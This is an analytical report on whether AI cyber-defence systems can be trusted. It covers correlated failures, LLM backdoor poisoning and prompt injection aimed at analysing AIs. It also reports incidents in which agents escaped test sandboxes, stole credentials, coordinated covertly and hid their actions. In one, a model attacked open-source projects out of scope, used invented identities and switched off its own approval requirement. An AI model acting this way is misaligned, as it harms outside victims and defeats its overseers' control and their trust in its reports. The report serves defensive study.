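The size of a cascade depends on $R$, the average number of further systems that each failed system brings down. If $R$ is below 1, a single failure leads to about $1/(1-R)$ failures in total, which is 2 if $R$ is 0.5 and 10 if $R$ is 0.9. A common-cause failure is worse because it starts many cascades at once. It can also raise $R$, since a hospital can't send patients to its neighbour if the same update has disabled both.

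AI may help least in a large cascade. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, AI struggles with new situations for which there is little historical data, and large cascades are rare and differ from one another. An AI that balances a grid well on ordinary days may therefore be unable to do so when half the grid is down.

### The monoculture argument

In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists, including Bruce Schneier, argued that Microsoft's dominance was a danger to security. Most of the world's computers ran its operating system, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it almost everywhere. The group borrowed the term *monoculture* from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crop if every field contains the same variety.

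Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a monoculture can do harm even if nothing breaks and nobody attacks it. In their model, several firms use algorithms to choose whom to hire. Each firm can make better choices by switching to a more accurate algorithm, but if they all switch to the same one, their choices as a group can get worse because they no longer judge candidates in different ways.

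Separate defences could fail together if they rely on the same AI product. Suppose the best product misses 5% of new kinds of attack and each of its competitors misses 8%. If ten hospitals all buy the best one, the same 5% of new attacks will go unnoticed at every hospital. If they buy ten different products whose misses are unrelated, nearly every new attack will be noticed by at least one hospital, which can warn the rest. Even if a fifth of the misses had a shared cause, only 1.6% of new attacks would escape all ten. But each hospital is safer with the best product until a warning arrives, so none has much reason to buy anything else.

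Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the hiring argument with real CVs. In their simulation, each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of this agreement was error.

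### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

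Flaws in the test may account for some of these shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it compared got wrong. In some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed, so it is not a beta factor either. A defence that only decides whether something is an attack can miss one in just one way, so the relevant measure is how often both systems fail on the same case.

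Experiments with AI-written programs come closer to measuring whether separate defences would fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs those people wrote failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. In the 2026 experiment, AI coding agents from several companies were given the same task. The 48 programs that passed a first test were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the wrong kind of circle around three points.

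Having three of the programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that caused over half of all the failures. Voting could not remove a mistake that most of the voters shared, and almost a third of the possible groups of three failed on some inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30%. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

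If the best models share more of their errors, AI defences may become less independent as they improve. They could still become safer, because better models make fewer errors. If each defence misses 10% of attacks and shares 20% of its misses with the others, then in the beta-factor model at least 2% of attacks get past all of them, however many defences are added. If each defence improves until it misses only 3%, that minimum falls to 1.5%, even if the shared part rises to half.

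### When one good defence is better

A defender with limited money may do better to maintain one defence well than to maintain several. In the opening example, three layers that each missed 10% of attacks together let about 2% through, so a single defence that missed 1% would do better. The three layers would beat it only if fewer than about 9% of their misses had a shared cause.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting lost some of these correct answers because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

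A security team could make more use of the differences between its systems by responding to an alarm from any one of them. But it would then get false alarms from every system too. If 15 systems each flagged one in every thousand harmless events, and no two flagged the same event, the team would have 15 times as many false alarms as with one system.

Using more products also creates more work and gives attackers more ways in. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid using different kinds of equipment because the extra complexity leads to maintenance mistakes. Adding security software is particularly risky because it often has deep access to the computer.

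The risk depends heavily on how the defender deploys the products. Suppose two products fail independently, and each misses 10% of attacks and has a 1% chance per year of crashing every computer it runs on. The defender could install one product on every computer, both on every computer, or one on half the computers and the other on the rest.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing every computer | Yearly chance of losing at least half | Chance that an attack on all computers gets into at least one |
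|---|---|---|---|
| One product everywhere | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Both products on every computer | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Each product on half the computers | 0.01% | 2% | 19% |

Installing both products on every computer protects best against intruders but worst against faulty updates. Dividing the computers between the products almost removes the risk of losing them all, but it gives intruders two defences to try. A hospital that could treat patients with half its computers might choose to divide them, but a law firm probably should not, because it could lose all its clients' secrets through a single computer.

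Conventional security tools can be a cheaper way to diversify defences than a second AI model. Ghanem points out that conventional code checkers and mathematical proofs do not learn from data, so for the flaws they cover, they don't share a model's blind spots. They miss other flaws, such as a rule that lets the wrong employee approve a payment. One good AI system and a conventional tool may therefore be less likely to fail together than two AI systems from rival companies, and easier to maintain.

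### Measuring independence

Nobody has yet measured directly how independent real AI defences are. Ghanem says his own claim, that models from one family fail together when they write, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis. He proposes a test that compares how often two systems actually fail together with how often they would do so if they were independent. Applied to two defences, it divides the share of attacks that both miss by the product of their separate miss rates:

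$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both miss})}{P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses})}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the number of attacks that both defences miss, divided by the number expected if they failed independently. A value of 1 indicates independence, and a higher value means that the defences tend to miss the same attacks. If each defence misses 10% of 10,000 test attacks and their failures are independent, about 100 attacks should get past both. If a fifth of each defence's misses had a shared cause, about 264 would get past both, and $\rho$ would be about 2.6.

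Two systems can fail together more often than chance predicts without sharing a flaw, because some attacks are hard for any defence. Suppose each system misses 2% of easy attacks and 18% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each system then misses 10% overall. If their failures are independent within each group, both will miss 1.64% of all attacks, more than the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) therefore compares systems on tasks of similar difficulty. Joint failures on easy tasks are the strongest evidence of a shared flaw, because both systems should have succeeded. In this example, independent systems would both miss only 4 in 10,000 easy attacks, so 40 would strongly suggest a shared flaw.

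When separate defences miss the same attack because they share a blind spot, replacing one with a less similar system should help. This won't help much against attacks that are hard for every system to stop, which need a better defence or a different kind of protection.

A defender would need about 3,000 varied test attacks, with none getting through, to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of attacks get past three layers. The result would apply only to attacks like those in the test, so skilled testers should also try to find attacks that defeat every layer at once, as a determined enemy would. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases secret, so that nobody can prepare for them, and repeating the measurement whenever a supplier changes a model.

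No single company sees enough failures to learn much about rare ones. The nuclear industry has dealt with this since 1994 by pooling its records in the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange. A similar exchange for AI defences could record which systems were running during each attack, which of them missed it, and which model, cloud and update channel each one used. Suppliers would have little reason to reveal this voluntarily, but governments and large customers could require it in their contracts.

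## Whether the defending system can be turned or act against its operators

A defending system that attackers have turned against its owner, or that takes harmful actions nobody asked for, can leave the owner much worse off than having no defence, because it is already inside the network and has permission to act there. If it only misses an attack, the owner is about as exposed as they would be without it. If the symmetry thesis is right, a strong defending system would also have most of an attacker's skills.

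A defending AI system can end up working against its operators if attackers deceive it through what it reads, if somebody corrupts it during training, or if it pursues its task by means nobody authorised.

| Failure | Where the fault enters | What the operators see | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | An email, file or web page that the AI reads | A normal report, or one odd action | Keeping the part that reads away from the part that acts |
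| Corrupted training | The data that taught the model | Normal behaviour until a hidden trigger appears | Inspecting the data, and a second defence of a different kind |
| Unauthorised means | The way the AI pursues its task | Success, with no sign of how the AI achieved it | Barriers and records that the AI can't change |

### Why attackers would aim at the defence

A defending AI has to read what attackers write. An email filter reads their emails, and an agent that reviews software reads whatever code strangers submit. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it examines as text, so a message hidden in a file may affect it as if the operator had written it.

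The system also has wide permissions. An agent that can isolate infected computers can also isolate healthy ones, and one that can reset passwords can lock out the staff. An intruder who turned the system against its operators would not need to break into each machine separately.

Silencing the AI may help an attacker even more, because operators take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance on any given day that an intruder is in a company's network, and the AI detects 95% of intruders and never raises false alarms. On a day with no alerts, the chance that an intruder is in the network is about 1 in 2,000. If half of all intruders can silence the AI, that chance rises to about 1 in 190, and the company can't tell the difference from the lack of alerts.

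*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. On this definition, a company that leaves the sensing to an AI can lose control through false reports alone. The company could still switch the AI off at any moment, but because of the false reports it would see no reason to. This can happen even if the AI isn't superintelligent.

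### Deceived by what it reads

The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign deceived Anthropic's agent by presenting their attacks as defensive testing. Attackers can also try to deceive a defender's AI. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described malware containing an instruction for any AI analysing it to report that it had found nothing. The models Check Point tested did not follow the instruction.

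That attempt was crude, and even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker. If a product misjudges only one in a hundred manipulated files, an attacker who can privately test 300 versions against a copy of the product has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and then needs to send only that one.

AI systems have begun to write such messages themselves. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes an agent that attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people will install. The agent submitted code with a hidden instruction aimed at AI systems, and a second agent then pretended to have reviewed the code. This happened in July 2026, during a British government test that went wrong.

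Deception can also spread from one AI to another. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, AI agents that use poisoned code repositories can copy harmful code into other programs and repositories without detecting it. Such attacks are already happening, though their effects may take weeks or months to appear. Some of the poisoned code may also enter new models' training data.

### Corrupted in training

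A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text to learn from. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

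For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. The attack may therefore be far easier than people thought.

The result was similar when the researchers retrained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger appeared. Using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. This matters for security companies because they may retrain their models on malware and attack records that attackers partly wrote.

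The study does not show that anyone could plant a backdoor in a finished commercial model. Its largest models were small by current standards; Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Gibberish would also be of little use to an intruder, because operators would notice it. An intruder would want a detector to call a harmful file harmless. Teaching it to do so seems no harder than teaching a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, another behaviour in the study, but that would need to be tested. Defenders have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. Ordinary performance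 tests will probably miss a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems even though no attacker had deceived or corrupted them. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards and was running them in an environment it believed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

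A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that the agents stole credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services.

METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. Agents used the board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted several days. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company's offices.

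Weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some agents also tampered with company systems or tried to hide what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026).

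If a defender used hundreds of copies of one model to guard its network, every copy would share any tendency to exceed instructions, and the copies might help one another do so.

### Unrequested attacks in simulation

In September 2026 AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the model, released by OpenAI that month, would attack outsiders without being asked. An AI wrote the 100 scenarios. In most of them, Astra had to solve a difficult hacking challenge and started with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The instructions listed the networks Astra was allowed to attack. The public internet was not among them, but Astra appeared to have access to it by accident.

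The test was entirely simulated, and another model, usually Claude Opus 5, generated the responses to Astra's commands. The testers had also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the separate filters that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking.

Astra tried to plant malicious code in an outside open-source project in 29% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which the testers tried on fewer scenarios, never did. In some runs Astra invented identities to deceive the project's developers, or made harmless contributions before the malicious one. The figures may understate the tendency, because some runs ended while the model was still trying to create an account.

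Clearer instructions made the most serious attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks, the testers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most serious attacks then fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%, which is still too high for a system with access to a hospital's network.

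Before the testers added that sentence, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs on those ten scenarios. The reply was always the same automated instruction to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic.

The main doubt about these results is that Astra may have attacked because it had concluded that nobody would be hurt, since it often pointed out signs that its surroundings were simulated. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and it once called a string of characters fake because it had miscounted them. Whatever it believed, it broke the rules of the test, and an operator can't rely on a system that follows rules only when it judges the situation to be real.

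OpenAI's own test results are more favourable. In a simulation of ordinary use, monitors raised 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks with Astra, compared with 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by Socket, which sells protection against supply chain attacks. The two findings are compatible because AISI looked for problems in situations where every permitted approach had failed. A defending AI would also face such situations, most likely during a serious attack.

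Even at a rate of one serious flag in about 1,600 tasks, an agent that handled 1,000 alarms a day would produce about four serious flags a week, though security work may differ from the tasks OpenAI simulated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### What the tests imply for deployed defenders

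The OpenAI and AISI tests used models with reduced safeguards, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never a product. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour AISI found in Astra (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). A company that buys a defending AI gets a different system from those tested, so the rates from these tests don't estimate how often a deployed defender would attack somebody.

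But defenders have good reasons to want some safeguards off. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, the safeguards on American frontier models hindered the work, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. As a supplier relaxes such safeguards for trusted defenders, the defenders' systems become more like the ones in these tests.

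The tests are also evidence of tendencies that filters hide but do not remove. Axios reports that every model AISI tested in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least occasionally, by taking prohibited or out-of-scope actions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. If a filter only hides this tendency, a defender's safety depends on the filter recognising every forbidden action, including ones its designers did not foresee. OpenAI accepts that safeguards for models as capable as Astra must cover unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse by people.

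### Were these failures of containment?

Woodward and Rogoyski object to the claim that OpenAI's models "went rogue" because, they argue, it shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed OpenAI's instruction to find complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced any limits. This makes the risk easier to manage, because any organisation can practise containment on its own network without owning a frontier model.

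Help Net Security reported that Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. In AISI's incident of 28 July 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a comparison of seven models over 122 runs. Willison found this "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled their classifiers.

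This explains how the agents reached real victims, but it doesn't fully explain why they attacked. AISI's added sentence gave Astra a clear limit, and Astra still broke it in 4 of 49 runs. Following vague instructions too literally also doesn't explain why some agents try to conceal their actions. The people who build and use these systems remain responsible for what the systems do, and have to plan for an AI that looks for ways round a barrier.

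A defending agent is also harder to contain than an agent being tested. A tester can in principle put an agent on a computer with no connection to anything, but a defending agent has to work on the live network, where the damage would occur. According to Dunton, in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AISI similarly concluded from its incident that capable agents with privileged access can cause harm when they exceed their authority.

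Even experts make mistakes when they build barriers. AISI and a specialist security firm designed a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review its security. A router error still let an AI agent send traffic as if it were already inside the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### Limiting what a turned system can do

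Narrow permissions help against all three failures because they limit the damage whatever the cause. A defender can also divide the work. For example, one model reads suspicious emails and can only return a label, such as "harmless", "suspicious" or "dangerous". A separate program, which never sees the emails, acts on the label. An attacker could still trick the model into choosing the wrong label, but could not use the model to reset a password.

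Limiting an AI's permissions doesn't stop it from failing to report an attack, because it needs no permission to say that all is well. Operators can send harmless test attacks through the network and check that the AI reports them, though this won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. Running a conventional detection tool alongside the AI gives them a second source of alerts that nobody can manipulate with hidden instructions.

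Operators need to keep records of the AI's actions on a system it can't alter, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done. Somebody also has to read the records in time. Dunton reports that AISI concluded live monitoring would have revealed its July incident sooner.

Astra's requests for permission show how human approval can fail even when an AI asks for it. The safest arrangement is for a separate program to block any sensitive action until a named person approves it, so that approval doesn't depend on how the AI interprets a reply. The AI must not be able to change that program's settings. According to Socket, in one of the cases that OpenAI's monitors flagged, Astra had enabled every available action and turned off the requirement that each one be approved.

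### How much of the speed survives

Requiring approval slows the response, but less than leaving the whole job to people does. Suppose an investigation takes a person three hours or an AI five minutes, and someone else then needs 15 minutes to approve the response. The table shows whether the defence would act in time if an alarm went off as the attack began.

| Who does the work | Time to respond | Attack lasting 15 hours | Attack lasting one hour | Attack lasting ten minutes |
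|---|---|---|---|---|
| People investigate and approve | 3 hours 15 minutes | In time | Too late | Too late |
| AI investigates, a person approves | 20 minutes | In time | In time | Too late |
| AI investigates and acts alone | 5 minutes | In time | In time | In time |

With approval, the AI still saves 175 of the 190 minutes it would save by acting alone. If the person on duty takes two hours to answer at night, the response takes 125 minutes and comes too late for the one-hour attack.

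Some of the most capable AI attacks still take long enough for people to intervene. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to gain control of the research systems in Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. Both succeeded in every completed run, but their safeguards were off and no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That deadline is demanding, but it leaves time for a person to approve a patch.

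When an attack leaves no time for approval, people can decide in advance which actions the AI may take alone, using tests like Chismon's. For example, the AI might disconnect a computer for 15 minutes, then reconnect it unless someone confirms the disconnection.

Limits on permissions can be worthwhile even if they make the AI less effective. In the break-even model, suppose an unrestricted AI cuts the expected loss from 100 to 40 while it works, but attackers who turn it cause a loss of 1,000. A restricted AI cuts the loss only to 55, but causes a loss of 400 if turned. If $p$ is the chance that attackers turn it, the restricted AI is the better choice when

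$$55 + 345p < 40 + 960p,$$

which means when $p$ is above about 2.4%. Below that, the limits cost more than they save. Nobody has a good estimate of $p$ for a real product, and a defender that attackers particularly want to reach should assume a higher figure than others.

Limiting how many actions the AI can take per hour by itself can preserve most of its speed. If a hospital could manage without $M$ of its computers, and its staff would need $h$ hours to notice that the AI was wrongly disconnecting them, the AI can safely disconnect up to $M/h$ an hour by itself. If the hospital can spare 160 computers and nobody is watching for eight hours at night, the cap is 20 an hour, and an attack that reached 500 computers an hour would spread much faster than the AI could disconnect them. If someone on duty would notice within 15 minutes, the cap rises to 640 an hour. A hospital that dismisses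 the staff who watch the AI at night because it works so well would therefore have to make the AI slower, or accept that a turned system could do more damage before morning.

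## Whether people can still supervise and take over

A person supervising an AI that defends a hospital adds protection only if they can tell when the AI is wrong and know what to do next. Both abilities tend to weaken once the AI does the everyday work. Much of the evidence comes from older automation in factories, aircraft and missile batteries, which people have supervised for decades.

### What automation leaves for people to do

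The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automating a job can make the human part of it harder. She describes designers who regard the operators of an industrial plant as unreliable and therefore automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

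Taking over an automated plant requires more skill than running it normally, because something has usually gone wrong, but its operators have had less practice. Their timing gets worse, and they forget how the plant behaves, because people best remember knowledge they use often. Bainbridge warns that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". The first operators of an automated plant can still draw on their years of running it by hand, so the problem may become serious only when a new generation replaces them.

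An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what is happening. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people monitoring a display on which little happens lose concentration after about half an hour. An automatic alarm can watch for them, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. And if designers gave a decision to a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, nobody can check each decision as it happens, and the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

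Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on training. Bauer's reliability paradox is much the same idea applied to AI.

Her argument combines several problems that need different remedies. Imagine a bank analyst whose AI has classified a real break-in as harmless. If the analyst could spot the mistake but accepts the AI's answer without enough checking, she shows *automation bias*. If she doubts the answer but no longer knows how to investigate, she has lost skill. If she could work it out in an hour but the intruder needs only ten minutes, she lacks time. Practice would restore her skill but would not give her the hour she needs, and a warning to be sceptical would help only with the bias.

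### The Patriot shootdowns

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. People may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or they may follow its wrong instruction. The best-known military example of the second involves Patriot, an American missile-defence system that can identify targets and fire at them automatically.

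Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile crew in Kuwait saw a symbol on their screen that stood for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It seemed to be heading towards them. Their equipment sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both people on board.

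The British inquiry report, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training did not focus on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Trust was only one of the causes. The jet's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was much too broad for the threat from Iraq. A more sceptical battery crew would have had little information to check the computer's classification against.

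Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered crews to make their launchers ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The officer either did not know or had forgotten what his order would do. A clearer display of the system's mode might have prevented that mistake, but telling him to trust the computer less would not have.

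John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the human side of these accidents. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft during the war. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The army's inquiry criticised the training as rote drills and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation.

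The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It thought the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very small chance of misidentifying each one was likely to get somebody killed. The board recommended giving operators more control.

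The Air Force went further and stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile can arrive before a unit has time to ask for permission. Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight, although no more Iraqi missiles came, so this was never tested. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but did not make their training much longer. Hawley now doubts that people can reliably supervise such systems at all. His opinion deserves weight because he warned of accidents like these in 1992, but he has also been committed to this view since then.

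### Does knowing about AI help?

A survey experiment suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make people defer to it more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some or all of its features hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

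People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those who got every round right.

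These figures measure deference rather than automation bias, because changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is correct. Among people in the experiment who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI used its advice better, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. The 16% figure is uncertain because few people were at the top of the knowledge scale.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults are a reasonable substitute for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. They may be right about the task, but the army had taught Patriot crews to trust their system, and a survey of the public can't measure the effect of that training. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of short introductory courses on AI. Operators probably need to learn how their own system fails, with examples of its mistakes.

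Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. An officer reading an AI's summary of intelligence reports may have hours to check the originals, while the Patriot crew had a minute. But people may not check even when they have time. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches because it believed a faulty accounting system. That system did not use AI, and the Post Office had plenty of time to question it.

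### Losing the skill

In June 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew put the plane into a stall and crashed, despite a warning that it was stalling. Kahn and colleagues report concern that Airbus's automation had left pilots with too little practice, but many confusing alerts also contributed. We can't tell from one crash how much lost skill was to blame.

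A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* comes closer to measuring it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to find growths. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4%, a fall of about a fifth.

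The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The doctors also did more colonoscopies in the second period and may have been more tired. The skill of piecing together an intrusion from network records may fade faster or more slowly than the skill of finding a growth on a video. The doctors were also experienced and had learned to work without AI, so the results can't show what happens to trainees who never do.

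A company could measure how using AI affects its security analysts' skills by giving them recorded attacks to investigate without it. It would need to run this test once before introducing the AI and again every few months. Without the first test, nobody could later tell how much skill the team had lost.

### When there is no time to take over

Training can't help people who have no time to act. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thinks designers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. That is a demanding standard for an AI protector whose failure could be catastrophic, because its designers would need a second automatic system they could trust when the first one failed.

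When a failure unfolds more slowly, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. A bank analyst, for example, might disconnect a database before investigating. This works best when stopping does little harm, as when the bank can do without that database for an hour. It is less useful to a pilot, who can't stop a plane in the air.

Commanders can also keep control of larger decisions even when they can't approve each action. Chin and colleagues argue that losing control at a lower level does not always mean losing it at a higher one. An officer who has no time to approve every interception can still decide which areas to defend, when a battery may fire automatically and when it must stop.

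Such decisions count as control only if they have the intended effect. Chin and colleagues' conditions for control include being able to change goals and having enough capacity to respond, which people may lack if they have too little time. The F/A-18 accident shows that people also need to understand what their orders will do. The officer had the authority to keep the launchers on standby, and the crews obeyed him, but he did not foresee what his order would set off. Officers who have only minutes to judge a nuclear alarm face the same difficulty with far more at stake.

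### Keeping people in practice

Planted test cases are a remedy for automation bias. A manager adds cases that the AI appears to have misjudged and counts how many the reviewers catch. If a reviewer checks 100 verdicts a day and the AI is wrong once in a thousand, she will see a real mistake about every ten days. One planted mistake a day would take about 1% of her time and give her ten times as many chances to spot an error. The results would also provide an estimate of how often she catches mistakes. If she caught 24 of 30 planted mistakes, her true detection rate would probably be between 63% and 90%.

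Bainbridge objects that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone deliberately makes it fail more often. Telling reviewers afterwards which mistakes were planted should reduce that problem. Some experimental evidence supports planting mistakes. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for hidden objects, as baggage screeners do. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback made people better at finding rare ones. Reviewing an AI's verdicts is a different task, so the method would still need to be tested on it.

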